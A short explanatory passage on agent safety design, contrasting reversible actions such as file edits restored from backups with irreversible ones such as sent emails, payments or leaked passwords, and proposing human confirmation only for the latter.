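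Stopping is often safer for a software agent than for a robot on a slope, which can roll backwards. An operator can also restore deleted files from a backup, but can't unsend an email that a stranger has read or make a leaked password secret again. A developer can therefore let an agent edit files freely in a folder with automatic backups, and require confirmation only for actions involving messages, payments or passwords.
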